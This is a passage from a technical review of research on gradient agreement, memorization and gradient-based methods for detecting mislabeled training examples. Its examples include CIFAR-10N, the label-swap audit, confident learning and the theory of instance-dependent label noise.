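|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 | 43.34 |
| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 | 25.90 |

The second experiment replaced half of the images with random pixels. With averaging, the network fit both the real images and the noise, but with the median it learned only the real images. When all the images were noise, the network memorized the training set with averaging and learned nothing with the median.

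The median narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy almost entirely by keeping the network from memorizing the noise, not by making it much better at recognizing new images. With half the images replaced by noise, averaging gave a training accuracy of 100%, so its gap implies a test accuracy of about 23%. The median gave a training accuracy below 50%, which implies a test accuracy of at most about 24%. The result is still good evidence about the mechanism, since the two methods differed only in how they combined the gradients.

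### Agreement on real images and on noise

Chatterjee and Zielinski also measured gradient agreement directly. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on a version in which every image was noise. Both reached almost perfect training accuracy, but only the first did well on new images.

In samples of 50,000 real images, m-coherence began near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few passes through the data, and stayed around 20 while most of the learning took place. On noise images it usually stayed below 5. A step on one real image therefore helped tens of others, while a step on a noise image helped only one or two.

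The m-coherence returned to about 1 by the end of training on both datasets. Chatterjee and Zielinski found the same rise and fall across several networks and datasets, with both real and random data, and they attribute it to optimization. An m-coherence of 5 could come from a network near its peak coherence on random data or from one that has almost fitted real images, so they also compared the two networks at equal training loss.

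Another experiment used real images but gave half of them random labels. The correctly labeled images had higher m-coherence than the wrongly labeled ones, and the network learned them much faster. However, Chatterjee and Zielinski note that accuracy on new images tends to fall as a network learns wrong labels. They suggest that the gradients of wrong labels may agree to some extent, which would let the errors spread to other images.

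Correct labels can also have little support. Chatterjee and Zielinski built two datasets from ImageNet, each with 500,000 training and 50,000 test images. "Easy ImageNet" contained images that a ResNet-50 reliably learns early, and "Hard ImageNet" contained images that it reliably learns late. Easy ImageNet had much higher m-coherence and a smaller generalization gap than Hard ImageNet.

The difference seemed to come from how the images affected one another in training, rather than from the individual images. When a network trained on just one image at a time, it needed about the same number of steps for easy and hard images. Easy images were faster to learn only in large groups, where learning some could help the network learn others. A network trained on hard images classified only 17% of new easy images correctly, compared with 71% for a network trained on easy images.

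The hard images kept their original labels, most of which were presumably correct. A reviewer who distrusted every label with little support would therefore question many unusual but correct examples.

### When memorized examples agree

AlexNet is the clearest exception to the hypothesis at the level of whole networks, because its m-coherence of 40 on noise images matches ResNet-50's on real images. In AlexNet, real images still produced a peak more than twice as high as noise did, and much earlier in training. But an m-coherence of 40 alone isn't enough to tell whether a network is learning or memorizing.

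Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the high value to averaging over layers, because the upper layers showed strong agreement and the first layer did not. They reproduce the effect in a two-layer network that memorizes four unrelated examples, where m-coherence is 1 in the first layer and 4, the maximum, in the second. The first layer fits each example separately, while the second only passes the result on and so does the same thing for all four.

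The same problem affects other measures of agreement, such as dot products and stiffness, when they are computed over the whole network. Measuring agreement only in an upper layer does not solve it, because strong agreement there can depend on memorization in lower layers.

Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, argues that the reasoning behind the hypothesis holds only at the very beginning of training. Shared directions dominate the total gradient while the network still gets most examples wrong. Once the network has fitted the ordinary examples, their gradients shrink and a few difficult examples can dominate the total instead.

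Carbonnelle trained a small network on artificial data with two classes of 15 clusters each. An example counted as difficult if it resembled the opposite class more than its own. The loss on difficult examples rose during the first steps, which indicates that their gradients conflicted with those of the easy examples. By about the sixth step, the difficult examples accounted for as much of the total loss as the easy ones.

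The data were artificial, but the result resembles the crossover Chatterjee found on handwritten digits. Chatterjee and Zielinski also accept that fewer examples dominate the gradient as training continues, and use this to explain why stopping early reduces overfitting. The objection therefore limits the hypothesis more than it refutes it. To find wrong labels, it is better to compare examples with the average gradient early in training, because later that average may come largely from difficult and mislabeled examples.

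### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly support a link between gradient agreement and generalization, but they also show that the link can fail in both directions. Ravikumar and colleagues confirm part of the earlier account, reporting that networks tend to learn less memorized examples before highly memorized ones.

Hölzl and colleagues tested their score, which compares each example's gradient with the last layer's weights, on CIFAR-10-N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators, who made some mistakes. As a network overfitted these labels, the score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on held-out images and 0.56 with training accuracy. The average gradient length had correlations of 0.24 with held-out accuracy and 0.90 with training accuracy. The direction of the gradients therefore contained information about generalization that their length did not.

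With completely random labels, by contrast, the average cosine between gradients and weights began near zero, then rose sharply as the network memorized the labels. The score for the whole set also rose sharply but later declined, even though the average cosine stayed high.

This is less surprising because the theory behind the score predicts alignment for data that a model can classify perfectly, and a network that has memorized random labels classifies its training data perfectly. The score also uses only the last layer, where Chatterjee and Zielinski's analysis suggests that the gradients of memorized examples can agree. Hölzl and colleagues argue that the score's rise and decline form a recognizable pattern, but a high score at a single moment cannot rule out memorization.

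Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, challenge the idea that networks memorize examples one by one. They trained convolutional networks on between one sixteenth and all of CIFAR-10, using true labels, random labels or random pixels. If each random label required its own separate fit, adding unrelated images should not reduce the number of times the network has to see each one. In fact the number fell. With a fixed batch size, they could describe the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images by the formula

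passes = a + b/n

The constant a was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 passes with 3,125 images but 36 with 50,000.

Attri and Guth have not identified the cause, and they propose testing whether gradient alignment explains it. One pass shows the network n images, so b/n passes always amount to about 75,000 image presentations, whatever the size or type of dataset. This would fit one possible explanation, a start-up phase in which all examples move the network away from poor initial parameters. Chatterjee and Zielinski gave this explanation for the very high m-coherence they observed on noise during the first few steps. If it applies here, memorized examples can briefly help one another without sharing any pattern.

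The benefit also depended on the training settings. When Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset size, the benefit disappeared for larger sets of random-pixel images, and the network did not fully memorize those sets within 100 passes.

Another of their experiments fits the original hypothesis better. They trained 20 networks on the same data from different random starting points. With true labels, the networks mostly made similar predictions on new images. With random labels, their predictions matched on the training images but were confident and conflicting on new ones, so memorizing the same labels had not led the networks to a common rule.

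In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved versions from throughout training. They counted a passage as memorized if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They compared 32 memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, 32 memorized passages that occurred up to five times, and 64 unmemorized passages.

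For each passage, they simulated a training step and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the direction that would reduce the passage's loss. Under plain gradient descent with a small step, the cosine would be close to 1. Pythia's training method rescales the step for each parameter, so the values are lower and vary between passages. In the one-billion-parameter model, the cosine for much of training averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized passages, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones.

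Updates from other training data, by contrast, tended to work against the frequent memorized passages, which may explain why the model needed to see them repeatedly. For rare memorized passages, the average alignment with other data was near zero, as the definition of memorization would suggest. But it was also near zero for passages the model had not memorized, so low agreement with other data did not show which rare passages the model had memorized.

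After 10,000 training steps, a simple classifier using only the loss predicted with 84.4% accuracy whether the model would memorize a passage. Adding the gradient measures raised the accuracy to 90.6%. The sample had only 128 passages, and Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to noisy labels.

Their results also complicate the idea that models learn general patterns first and memorize later. By step 10,000, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages, at about the time its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off. For the frequent passages, repetition may be part of the reason. Copies of the same passage have identical gradients at any given moment, so they reinforce one another just as examples of a general pattern do.

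*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict how a fluid will move, one time step after another. The same physical law applies at every moment, so a model that had learned the law should improve its predictions for late moments when it trains on early ones. To test this, Amarel and colleagues measured the overlap between gradients from different times and from different types of starting conditions, adjusting for how strongly each parameter change affects the model's output.

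In both network designs that Amarel and colleagues tested, gradients overlapped strongly only between nearby moments in flows with the same type of starting conditions. Yet the models predicted a single step ahead on test data with low error. Amarel and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to interpolate between similar states rather than a general law. Gradient agreement can thus show how widely a pattern applies, which may not be visible in ordinary test error. The result also means that a correct example's gradient may agree only with those of a small group of similar examples, even when the same rule governs all the data.

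Most experiments comparing right and wrong labels used scattered errors. Researchers shuffled labels, drew them at random or replaced photographs with noise, so the corrupted examples had little in common by design. The human errors in CIFAR-10-N may have been more regular, but Hölzl and colleagues' comparison does not separate repeated errors from isolated ones. These tests therefore do not yet cover an annotator who nearly always prefers the longer answer, since judgements that follow such a rule can produce gradients that share a direction.

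## Finding scattered wrong labels from gradients

Scattered wrong labels, such as slips, should be the easiest kind to find from gradients, because few other examples support them. Some detectors use the gradient's size, others use its direction, and a method from November 2026 uses only its location, meaning which of the network's weights it falls on.

When a score is computed matters as much as which property it uses. Networks tend to fit correct labels first, so even simple scores work early in training, but most become much less useful later.

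### Gradient size

The simplest score is the *gradient norm*, the length of an example's gradient. Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". A network that has learned what cats look like gives "dog" a low probability, so the prediction error and the gradient are both large.

*Self-influence* estimates how much a gradient step on an example would lower the loss on that same example. It is proportional to the squared gradient norm, so it gives almost the same information as the norm. Both scores shrink as the network memorizes the label.

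TracIn, which Garima and colleagues developed from the dot-product rule, keeps the earlier evidence by adding up an example's self-influence over several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Suppose the mislabeled cat has gradient lengths of 3, 1 and 0.1 at three checkpoints, while a correctly labeled cat has lengths of 1, 0.2 and 0.1. At the last checkpoint, both have a self-influence of 0.01. If the step size stays the same, the totals are proportional to 10.01 and 1.05, so the mislabeled cat still scores much higher.

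A large gradient shows only that the model fits a label badly. That can also happen with a correctly labeled image of a cat in an unusual pose.

### Gradient direction

The direction of the gradient could help tell these cases apart. A mislabeled cat should produce a gradient that opposes those of other cats, while an unusual cat may produce one that is mostly unrelated to any other.

A classifier that still gives "cat", "dog" and "truck" a probability of ⅓ each has a prediction error of (−⅔, ⅓, ⅓) for a picture labeled "cat" and (⅓, −⅔, ⅓) for one labeled "dog". The dot product of these two errors is −⅓, and that of either error with itself is ⅔. Multiplying these by the similarity of the network's representations of the two pictures gives the dot products of their last-layer gradients. If the similarity is 0.9 for two cats and 0.3 for a cat and a dog, the gradient of a cat mislabeled "dog"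 has a dot product of −0.3 with that of a correctly labeled cat and 0.2 with that of a correctly labeled dog, so it opposes the gradient from its true class more strongly than it aligns with the one from its false class.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, found this kind of conflict in a small network with three classes. They also found that, among correctly labeled film reviews, gradients from the same class nearly always had positive dot products, while dot products between classes clustered sharply around zero and were negative as often as positive. Averaging over all classes therefore adds a lot of noise to a score.

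Their solution modifies influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much one training example helps or harms the model's performance on others. The modified score averages an example's influence on each class separately and keeps the lowest average. The example's true class is unknown, but a wrong label should conflict with it most, so the lowest average should come from that class.

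The comparison examples normally have trusted labels, but Nguyen and colleagues also tried using a random part of the noisy training data. They tested this on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, after adding random label errors. Among the 20% of labels ranked most suspect, 64% were wrong with the class-based dot product, compared with 34% with the ordinary one. Among the top 5%, the two did about equally well, with 74% and 75%.

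The class-based version did not improve results when Nguyen and colleagues used cosines, which ignore gradient length. They explain that wrong labels tend to have longer gradients, so a cosine discards useful evidence. A dot product therefore succeeds partly because it includes gradient length.

Other methods use gradient direction to change the training. *Label Noise Reduction Without Assumptions* (Wei, 2020) gave more weight to examples whose gradients resembled others in the same batch. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label noise, this raised a small network's accuracy from 55.7% to 57.1%. Ignoring every wrong label, which requires knowing them all, raised it to 62.3%, so the method achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. It worked best when it compared each example with only the four most similar ones in a batch of 128, which makes sense if most of the others belong to different classes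 and their gradients are mainly noise.

*Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal* (Sedova, Zellinger and Roth, 2023) presents AGRA, a method that either uses or skips each training example. For each training batch, AGRA draws a second batch from the same data and computes that batch's overall gradient. It then skips any example in the first batch whose gradient has a cosine similarity of zero or less with the overall gradient. It tests skipped examples again in the next epoch (pass through the training data).

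The decision can change because the model changes. Sedova and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "by no means great" but is labeled "positive". A model that knows nothing about sentiment may learn from it that "great" is a positive word. Once the model understands negation, training on the same review makes it worse.

AGRA raised the average score of a simple classifier on five text datasets from 60.4 to 67.7. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the 67.7 average uses whichever AGRA variant did best on each dataset's test data. On a dataset of spam text messages, the variants' scores ranged from 49.1 to 87.7.

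AGRA was also a poor detector of wrong labels. On a set of YouTube comments, it skipped many correct labels and kept many wrong ones, and in some cases its mistakes outnumbered its correct decisions. The classifier's accuracy still rose from 87.4% to 93.9%, close to the 94.8% it reached with true labels. Higher accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify wrong labels for a reviewer.

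Outlier gradient analysis, which Chhabra and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies a general-purpose outlier detector to the gradients of the training examples. This avoids the compute-intensive curvature calculations in standard influence functions. The method relies on harmful examples being rare and having unusual gradients, which is plausible for scattered labeling mistakes.

### How the label-swap audit works

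Someone who takes over a finished model may have its training data but no checkpoints and no labels known to be correct. By then, the model has often memorized the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the *label-swap audit* for this situation. The audit tests whether an example's gradient would look more typical with a different label.

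The audit has six steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each example's loss with its given label, using only certain weights in the later layers.
2. Take the absolute value of every entry and divide by the sum of these values. The result is the *gradient allocation*, which lists each weight's share of the gradient.
3. Average the allocations of all examples that have the same given label. This gives a mean for each class.
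4. Calculate the example's margin, which is the cosine between its allocation and its own class mean, minus its highest cosine with any other class mean. Leave the example out of its own class mean.
5. Relabel the example as that closest other class and recompute the gradient, allocation and margin.
6. Flag the given label as wrong if the margin is higher with the new label.

Let g(y) be the example's gradient with label y, and let μ_c be the mean allocation for class c. In symbols, the allocation and margin are

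q(y) = |g(y)| / (sum of the entries of |g(y)|)

m(y) = cos(q(y), μ_y) − highest cos(q(y), μ_c) over all c ≠ y

The audit flags the label when m(a) > m(y), where a is the closest other class. The difference m(a) − m(y) is a suspicion score.

The second step removes size and sign, so the gradients (0.2, −0.6, 0, 0.2) and (−0.0002, 0.0006, 0, 0.0002) have the same allocation, (0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.2).

The remaining information is useful when, for example, a picture of a cat is mislabeled. The gradient for a weight is the activity at its input times the error signal at its output, summed over the parts of the picture. The activity depends on the picture of the cat, while the pattern of the error signal depends largely on the wrong label.

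Suppose four weights connect two inputs to two outputs in a classifier with several classes. Cats activate the inputs with strengths 0.8 and 0.2, and dogs with 0.2 and 0.8. The error signals at the outputs have relative sizes of 0.8 and 0.2 for the label "cat", and 0.2 and 0.8 for "dog". If correctly labeled examples determine the class means, the allocations are as follows:

| Picture and label | Allocation | Cosine with cat mean | Cosine with dog mean | Margin |
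|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labeled "cat" | (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Dog labeled "dog" | (0.04, 0.16, 0.16, 0.64) | 0.22 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Cat labeled "dog" | (0.16, 0.64, 0.04, 0.16) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The mislabeled cat's gradient combines the activity of a cat with the error pattern of the label "dog", so it fits neither class well. Relabeling the example as a cat raises its margin from 0 to 0.78, so the audit flags it. Changing the correctly labeled cat's label to "dog" would lower its margin from 0.78 to 0, so the audit does not flag it.

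The relabeling step matters most when wrong labels are common. In one test, 58% of the labels were wrong at random, which distorted the class means. Early in training, only 4% of the examples had a negative margin with their given label. The full audit flagged 59% because it compares two labels for the same example using the same distorted means.

### Why the signal survives memorization

As the network memorizes the label "dog" for the cat, the error signal shrinks. If it shrinks by a factor of 1,000 everywhere, so does every entry in the gradient, and the allocation stays the same. The loss and the gradient norm shrink with the error signal, so they become much less useful for distinguishing the mislabeled cat from a correctly labeled dog.

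Memorization also changes the activity inside the network, but it affects earlier layers less than the final one. Li and colleagues tested this by running the audit on different parts of ViT-S, a small image transformer, across 11 combinations of datasets and label noise. When they used only the final classification layer, the average AUC dropped from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 at the end of training. With the network's last main block, the average AUC at the end of training was 0.932, and with the last four blocks it was 0.958.

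The network's final features may even point away from a mislabeled example's true class. Across the experiments with known true classes, the audit suggested the true class for 39% to 93% of wrong labels, with a median of 73%. The nearest other class in the final features was the true one for at most 8%. In fitting a cat mislabeled "dog", the network had moved its final representation of that cat away from the other cats.

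### Results on memorized labels

For the main test, Li and colleagues used the noisiest set of human labels in CIFAR-10N, called "worst", in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. They took a ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on these labels for 40 epochs. By then, it reproduced the wrong label for 99% of the mislabeled images. They then audited 5,000 random training images and averaged the results over five training runs.

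| Score | What it needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | final model | 0.965 |
| Margin from final features | final model | 0.843 |
| Loss | final model | 0.757 |
| Gradient norm | final model | 0.748 |
| Self-influence | final model | 0.747 |
| TracIn | five checkpoints | 0.934 |
| Confident learning | four more training runs | 0.967 |

Of the methods that used just the final model, only the audit came close to the methods with more information. It flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Flagging labels that differed from the model's predictions caught about 1% of the wrong labels, because the model's predictions now matched almost all of them.

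Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in 22 image settings with two kinds of network. The audit had an average AUC of 0.949 and beat every other score from the final model in all 22. TracIn's average of 0.935 was not significantly different. The audit's lowest AUC, 0.839, was on a dataset where the wrong labels fell mostly on ambiguous photographs.

About 50 images per class were enough to estimate the class means. With ten classes, auditing 500 images gave about the same AUC as auditing all 50,000. With 100 classes, auditing 500 images gave an AUC of only about 0.80 or less, but auditing 5,000 came within 0.01 of the AUC for the full set.

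The auditor can also run the audit without seeing the data. For K classes, the decision depends on only 2K + 4 numbers per example, or 24 for CIFAR-10, which the data's owner can calculate and send. To test how much these numbers reveal, Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from them. Among 1,000 candidate images, the reconstruction was closest to the original in 0.67% of cases, compared with 3.0% when the decoder received the network's final features and 0.1% for random guessing.

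### Counting the wrong labels

The share of labels that the audit flags is also an estimate of the share that are wrong. The two are related by a simple identity. The share of all labels that are both flagged and wrong equals the flagged share times the precision. It also equals the true share of wrong labels times the recall. Therefore

flagged share = true share × recall / precision

In the main test, 1,970 of the 5,000 audited labels (39.4%) were wrong. The audit had a recall of 0.72, so it found about 1,418 of them. Its precision was 0.97, so it must have flagged about 1,462 labels in total, or 29.2% of those audited. The measured figure was 28.9%, and the difference comes from rounding.

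The estimate was too low because the audit missed more wrong labels than it flagged correct ones by mistake. After two epochs, these errors nearly cancelled out, and the audit flagged 38.8% of the labels. But an early estimate can also be too high. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the audit flagged 9% of the correct labels in the clean dataset after two epochs, when the network still misclassified about 9% of the images. After 40 epochs, it flagged 1%.

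Someone without true labels can't calculate recall or precision, so they can't use the identity to correct the flagged share. Li and colleagues suggest checking the network's accuracy on its given labels. If it is close to 100%, the network has probably memorized the wrong labels, and the flagged share is more likely to be a lower bound on the share of wrong labels.

### Confident learning and retraining

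To avoid memorization, *Confident learning* judges each image using only a model that was not trained on it. Li and colleagues split the training set into four parts and trained four more networks, each on three of the parts. Each network then predicted the labels of its held-out part. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the networks give that class on images labeled with it. If an image's probability for a different class exceeds that class's threshold, that class may be the true one.

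Over 11 settings, confident learning had an average AUC of 0.969 and the audit had 0.958, which was not a significant difference. Confident learning estimated the error rate better, averaging 93% of the true rate compared with the audit's 74%, but its flags had a lower average precision, 0.85 compared with 0.94. Its four extra training runs took about 23 minutes on one graphics processor, while the audit took 14 seconds.

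Li and colleagues also removed the suspect images and trained the networks again. On CIFAR-10N "worst", accuracy on correctly labeled test images changed as follows:

| Images removed before retraining | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| As many random images as the audit flagged | 73.0% |
| As many of the highest-loss images | 81.0% |
| Images flagged by the audit | 89.1% |
| Images flagged by confident learning | 90.5% |

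The random removals show that accuracy rose because of which images the audit flagged, not because the dataset was smaller. Across the 11 settings, average accuracy was 90.2% after removing the images flagged by the audit and 90.3% after removing those flagged by confident learning. The audit raised accuracy most on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, from 48.1% to 94.7%. When all the labels were correct, retraining without the flagged images changed accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points.

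### Signs, early checkpoints and text

Li and colleagues tested whether the audit succeeds because the gradients of wrong labels point in different directions from those of right ones. They ran the same audit on CIFAR-10N "worst" with different versions of the gradient.

| Quantity | AUC after 2 epochs | AUC after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, normalized (the allocation) | 0.992 | 0.965 |
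| Absolute values, not normalized | 0.974 | 0.784 |
| Signed values, normalized | 0.895 | 0.765 |
| Loss, for comparison | 0.980 | 0.757 |

Keeping the signs preserves the gradient's direction, which measures of gradient agreement use. After memorization, however, the signed version did barely better than the loss. The weights that the gradients involved, regardless of sign, distinguished the wrong labels. This may be because gradients from the same class often involve the same weights with opposite signs, so they cancel in a signed average but add up in an average of absolute values.

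The allocation therefore cannot show whether a step on one example helps or harms another. In the toy reward model, judgement A and the slip C have opposite gradients, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), but the same allocation, (1, 0).

This is a serious problem for the chatbot company. With the standard loss for comparing two answers, swapping the label multiplies the whole gradient by a negative number, so the allocation stays the same. The same is true of any two-class classifier with the usual loss. In both cases, the audit can only check which class mean an example is closer to. This can still work if the two classes have different content, such as positive and negative reviews. But if the company shows its answers in random order, "first answer better" and "second answer better" don't differ in content. The two class means should then be almost identical, and the audit in its present form would have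 no way to find the wrong labels.

After two epochs, the plain loss already had an AUC of 0.980 (second column of the table), higher than the audit's 0.965 on the finished model. Li and colleagues report both figures for eight combinations of network and labels, and the early loss beat the late audit in seven of them. The audit also does slightly better than the loss at an early checkpoint. But a developer who controls the training can get most of the benefit by recording each example's loss before memorization begins, so the audit is mainly useful to people who have only the finished model.

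Results on text were much weaker. Li and colleagues trained three language models on several classification tasks, with about 40% of the labels wrong. Across nine combinations of model and task, the audit's AUC averaged 0.723, which means it ranked more than a quarter of the pairs of one wrong and one correct label in the wrong order. It still beat the other scores from the final model, which averaged between 0.53 and 0.58, but not TracIn, which averaged 0.760.

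The results also varied between runs. For one model on a task about duplicate questions, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.84. Once the models had memorized the wrong labels, the audit usually flagged 1% to 12% of the examples, far fewer than were mislabeled.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. The audit averaged 0.68 on tasks with two classes and 0.76 on those with three or four, which fits the point about swapping labels. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and even 0.76 is well below most of the image results.

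### An independent benchmark

The people who designed AGRA and the label-swap audit also ran the tests of them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) makes a broader comparison, of 25 detectors in 17 settings with image or tabular data. All 25 use the model's predictions, and none uses gradients.

For each setting, Pickler and colleagues assumed that a reviewer checks as many labels as there are errors, and measured the share of errors the reviewer would miss. This makes methods easy to compare, although a real reviewer would not know the number of errors in advance.

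The most reliable method was a new combination the researchers devised. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over all training epochs and compares the given label with the most probable other class. If the cat labeled "dog" had an average probability of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", its score would be ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. A positive score makes the label suspect. A correctly labeled dog with 0.8 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat" would score ln(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. Like TracIn, the average preserves evidence from before memorization.

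The table shows the share of wrong labels each method missed. For confident learning, it gives the best result from four versions that use separately trained models.

| Dataset | Labels wrong | Averaged predictions | Final loss | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 20% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10N "worst" | 40% | 12.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 28.4% | 32.3% | 33.1% |
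| Food-101N, food pictures from the web | 19% | 35.1% | 43.8% | 44.5% |

The final loss did much better here than in the tests by Li and colleagues, probably because Pickler and colleagues chose the length of training that gave the best accuracy on held-back data. Most of their models had not memorized many wrong labels by then. This also helps explain why training separate models, as confident learning does, brought no consistent benefit. The extra models protect against memorization, but each learns from less data, and their predictions may not be directly comparable.

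Neither the benchmark nor the audit's own tests include the most useful comparison, which is between gradient-based scores and predictions averaged over training. Pickler and colleagues tested no gradient-based score and no text, and Li and colleagues did not test averaged predictions. Averaged predictions are a strong alternative when a developer can record them, because they need only one number per class for each example and epoch.

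*LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) compares a gradient-based score with other ways of finding wrong labels. The test used a set of medical images with 20% symmetric noise added to the labels. The gradient-based score, which measures how much an example's gradients vary during training, had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.865 for a margin averaged over training. The paper's own method, which learns a trust value for each label, reached 0.984. The trust value falls when the label's loss is higher than the model's general uncertainty about the image would suggest. The comparison covers only one dataset and one level of random noise, so it is weak evidence for the same ranking elsewhere.

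Most detectors in the benchmark did no better than chance within one of the 14 classes in Clothing1M. In that class, 1,185 of the 1,334 labels that Pickler and colleagues could check were wrong.

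## Labelling errors that depend on the example

Errors that cluster, as they did in that class of Clothing1M, are harder to find than scattered ones, and human errors tend to cluster. CIFAR-10H contains about 51 people's labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Li and colleagues trained networks on one randomly chosen person's label per photograph, and about 5% of these labels were wrong. Photographs for which fewer than 90% of people had chosen the true class received 62% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones. These figures imply an error rate of about 25% on those photographs and 2% on the rest.

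The picture itself often shows why people mislabel it. Chen and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that could be mistaken for a 6 and an aeroplane that could be mistaken for a ship. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that for one group of CIFAR-100 pictures officially labelled "flatfish", people more often answer "man", presumably because the pictures also show a man. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes medical diagnosis as the textbook case, since the quality and difficulty of a scan affect how accurately doctors label it. The chatbot company should expect errors in its comparisons to depend on the example too, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that judges disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

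### How a wrong label gains support

The mislabeled cat in the previous section was easy to recognize. The network represented it as similar to other cats (0.9) and not very similar to dogs (0.3), so the gradient for its wrong label "dog" opposed the gradients of correctly labeled cats.

Now suppose a cat has a similarity of 0.6, in the network's representation, to both a typical cat and a typical dog. If it is labelled "dog", its gradient has a dot product of −0.2 with a typical cat's gradient and 0.4 with a typical dog's. If it is labelled "cat", the two values swap. The gradients support both labels equally, so they provide no evidence about which is right.

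Other mislabeled cats make this worse. If annotators label two cats as dogs and the cats have a similarity of 0.9, the dot product of their gradients is 0.6, so learning either error helps the network learn the other. Human errors often have this form. In a case study of CIFAR-10, *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that when people mislabeled an image, they tended to choose the label of the nearest cluster of images in a separate network's representation.

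Chen and colleagues created example-dependent labelling errors artificially. They trained a network on the original labels, averaged its predictions over all epochs and selected the images to which it gave the highest average probability of some wrong class. They then relabelled each of these images as that class. With the same share of wrong labels, networks fitted these errors more easily than random ones and reached a lower peak accuracy on test images. On handwritten digits, test accuracy began to fall very early in training. The networks still learned general patterns before they memorized errors, but this order was less pronounced. Since a network chose the errors, they may be easier for networks to learn than human errors.

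Correct labels can still clearly dominate early training when the labelling errors are human. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracked gradient alignment on the CIFAR-10N "worst" labels. Early in training, the gradients favoured the true class most strongly, even for mislabelled images. The mislabelled images dominated the gradient only after the network had fitted most of the correctly labelled ones.

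### When noisy labels still teach the right answer

When there are two possible answers, training teaches a model to prefer the wrong one if annotators mislabel the input more than half the time. *CleanRM* (2026), which studies reward models trained on feedback such as clicks and likes, splits the expected loss on an example into a part for the correct label and a part for the wrong one. If the label is wrong with probability ρ, the two parts have weights of 1 − ρ and ρ. When the model is undecided between the two answers, the parts push it equally hard in opposite directions before weighting, so the average push towards the correct answer is proportional to 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.2, this push is 60% as strong as it would be without labelling errors. With ρ = 0.6, it is negative, so the model learns the wrong answer.

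Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, turn this threshold of one half into a theorem. They consider two classes and a probability f(x) of a wrong label that may depend on the input x but not on its true class. Let η(x) be the probability that the true label of x is positive, and η̄(x) the probability that its given label is positive. Then

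η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2f(x)) × (η(x) − ½)

If f(x) is below ½ for every input, both sides have the same sign, so the more likely label is the same in the noisy data as in the clean data. A model that predicts the noisy labels as well as possible therefore also predicts the true labels as well as possible. If a model falls short of the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels, its shortfall on the true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2f) times as large, where f is the highest error probability for any input. That factor is 5 if annotators are wrong at most 40% of the time on any input, and 50 if the limit is 49%.

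The theorem covers only plain accuracy, and it assumes a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier and enough data to find it. Suppose a clinic wants to examine everyone whose risk of a disease is at least 20%. In noisy data, the correct cut-off is still 20% for patients whose labels are always right, but it is 38% for patients whose labels are wrong 30% of the time, so the clinic would have to know each patient's error rate. Ranking positive examples above negative ones, which AUC measures, is possible under a further condition, roughly that errors are most common where the true label is most uncertain.

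*Label Noise* (2024) extends the theory to more than two classes. It measures how much signal remains in the labels at each input and proves nearly matching upper and lower limits on how well any method can do. Training as if all the labels were correct achieves nearly the best possible worst-case result.

These theorems about classifiers also matter for finding errors. When each input has only one right label and a classifier has learned all of them, the wrong labels are those that differ from its predictions. In practice, a large network may memorize the wrong labels before anyone compares them with its predictions.

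### A perfect selection can still leave gaps

Chen and colleagues point out that even if a detector works perfectly and a developer deletes every wrong label, the remaining data may still be misleading.

A dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of cats, 900 ordinary and 100 hard to recognize. If annotators mislabel 40% of the cats regardless of the photograph, deleting the errors leaves about 540 ordinary cats and 60 hard ones, so the training set is smaller but keeps the original nine-to-one ratio. If annotators instead mislabel all the hard cats and none of the ordinary ones, deleting the errors leaves 900 ordinary cats and no hard ones, so no method can learn from the remaining photographs what a hard cat looks like.

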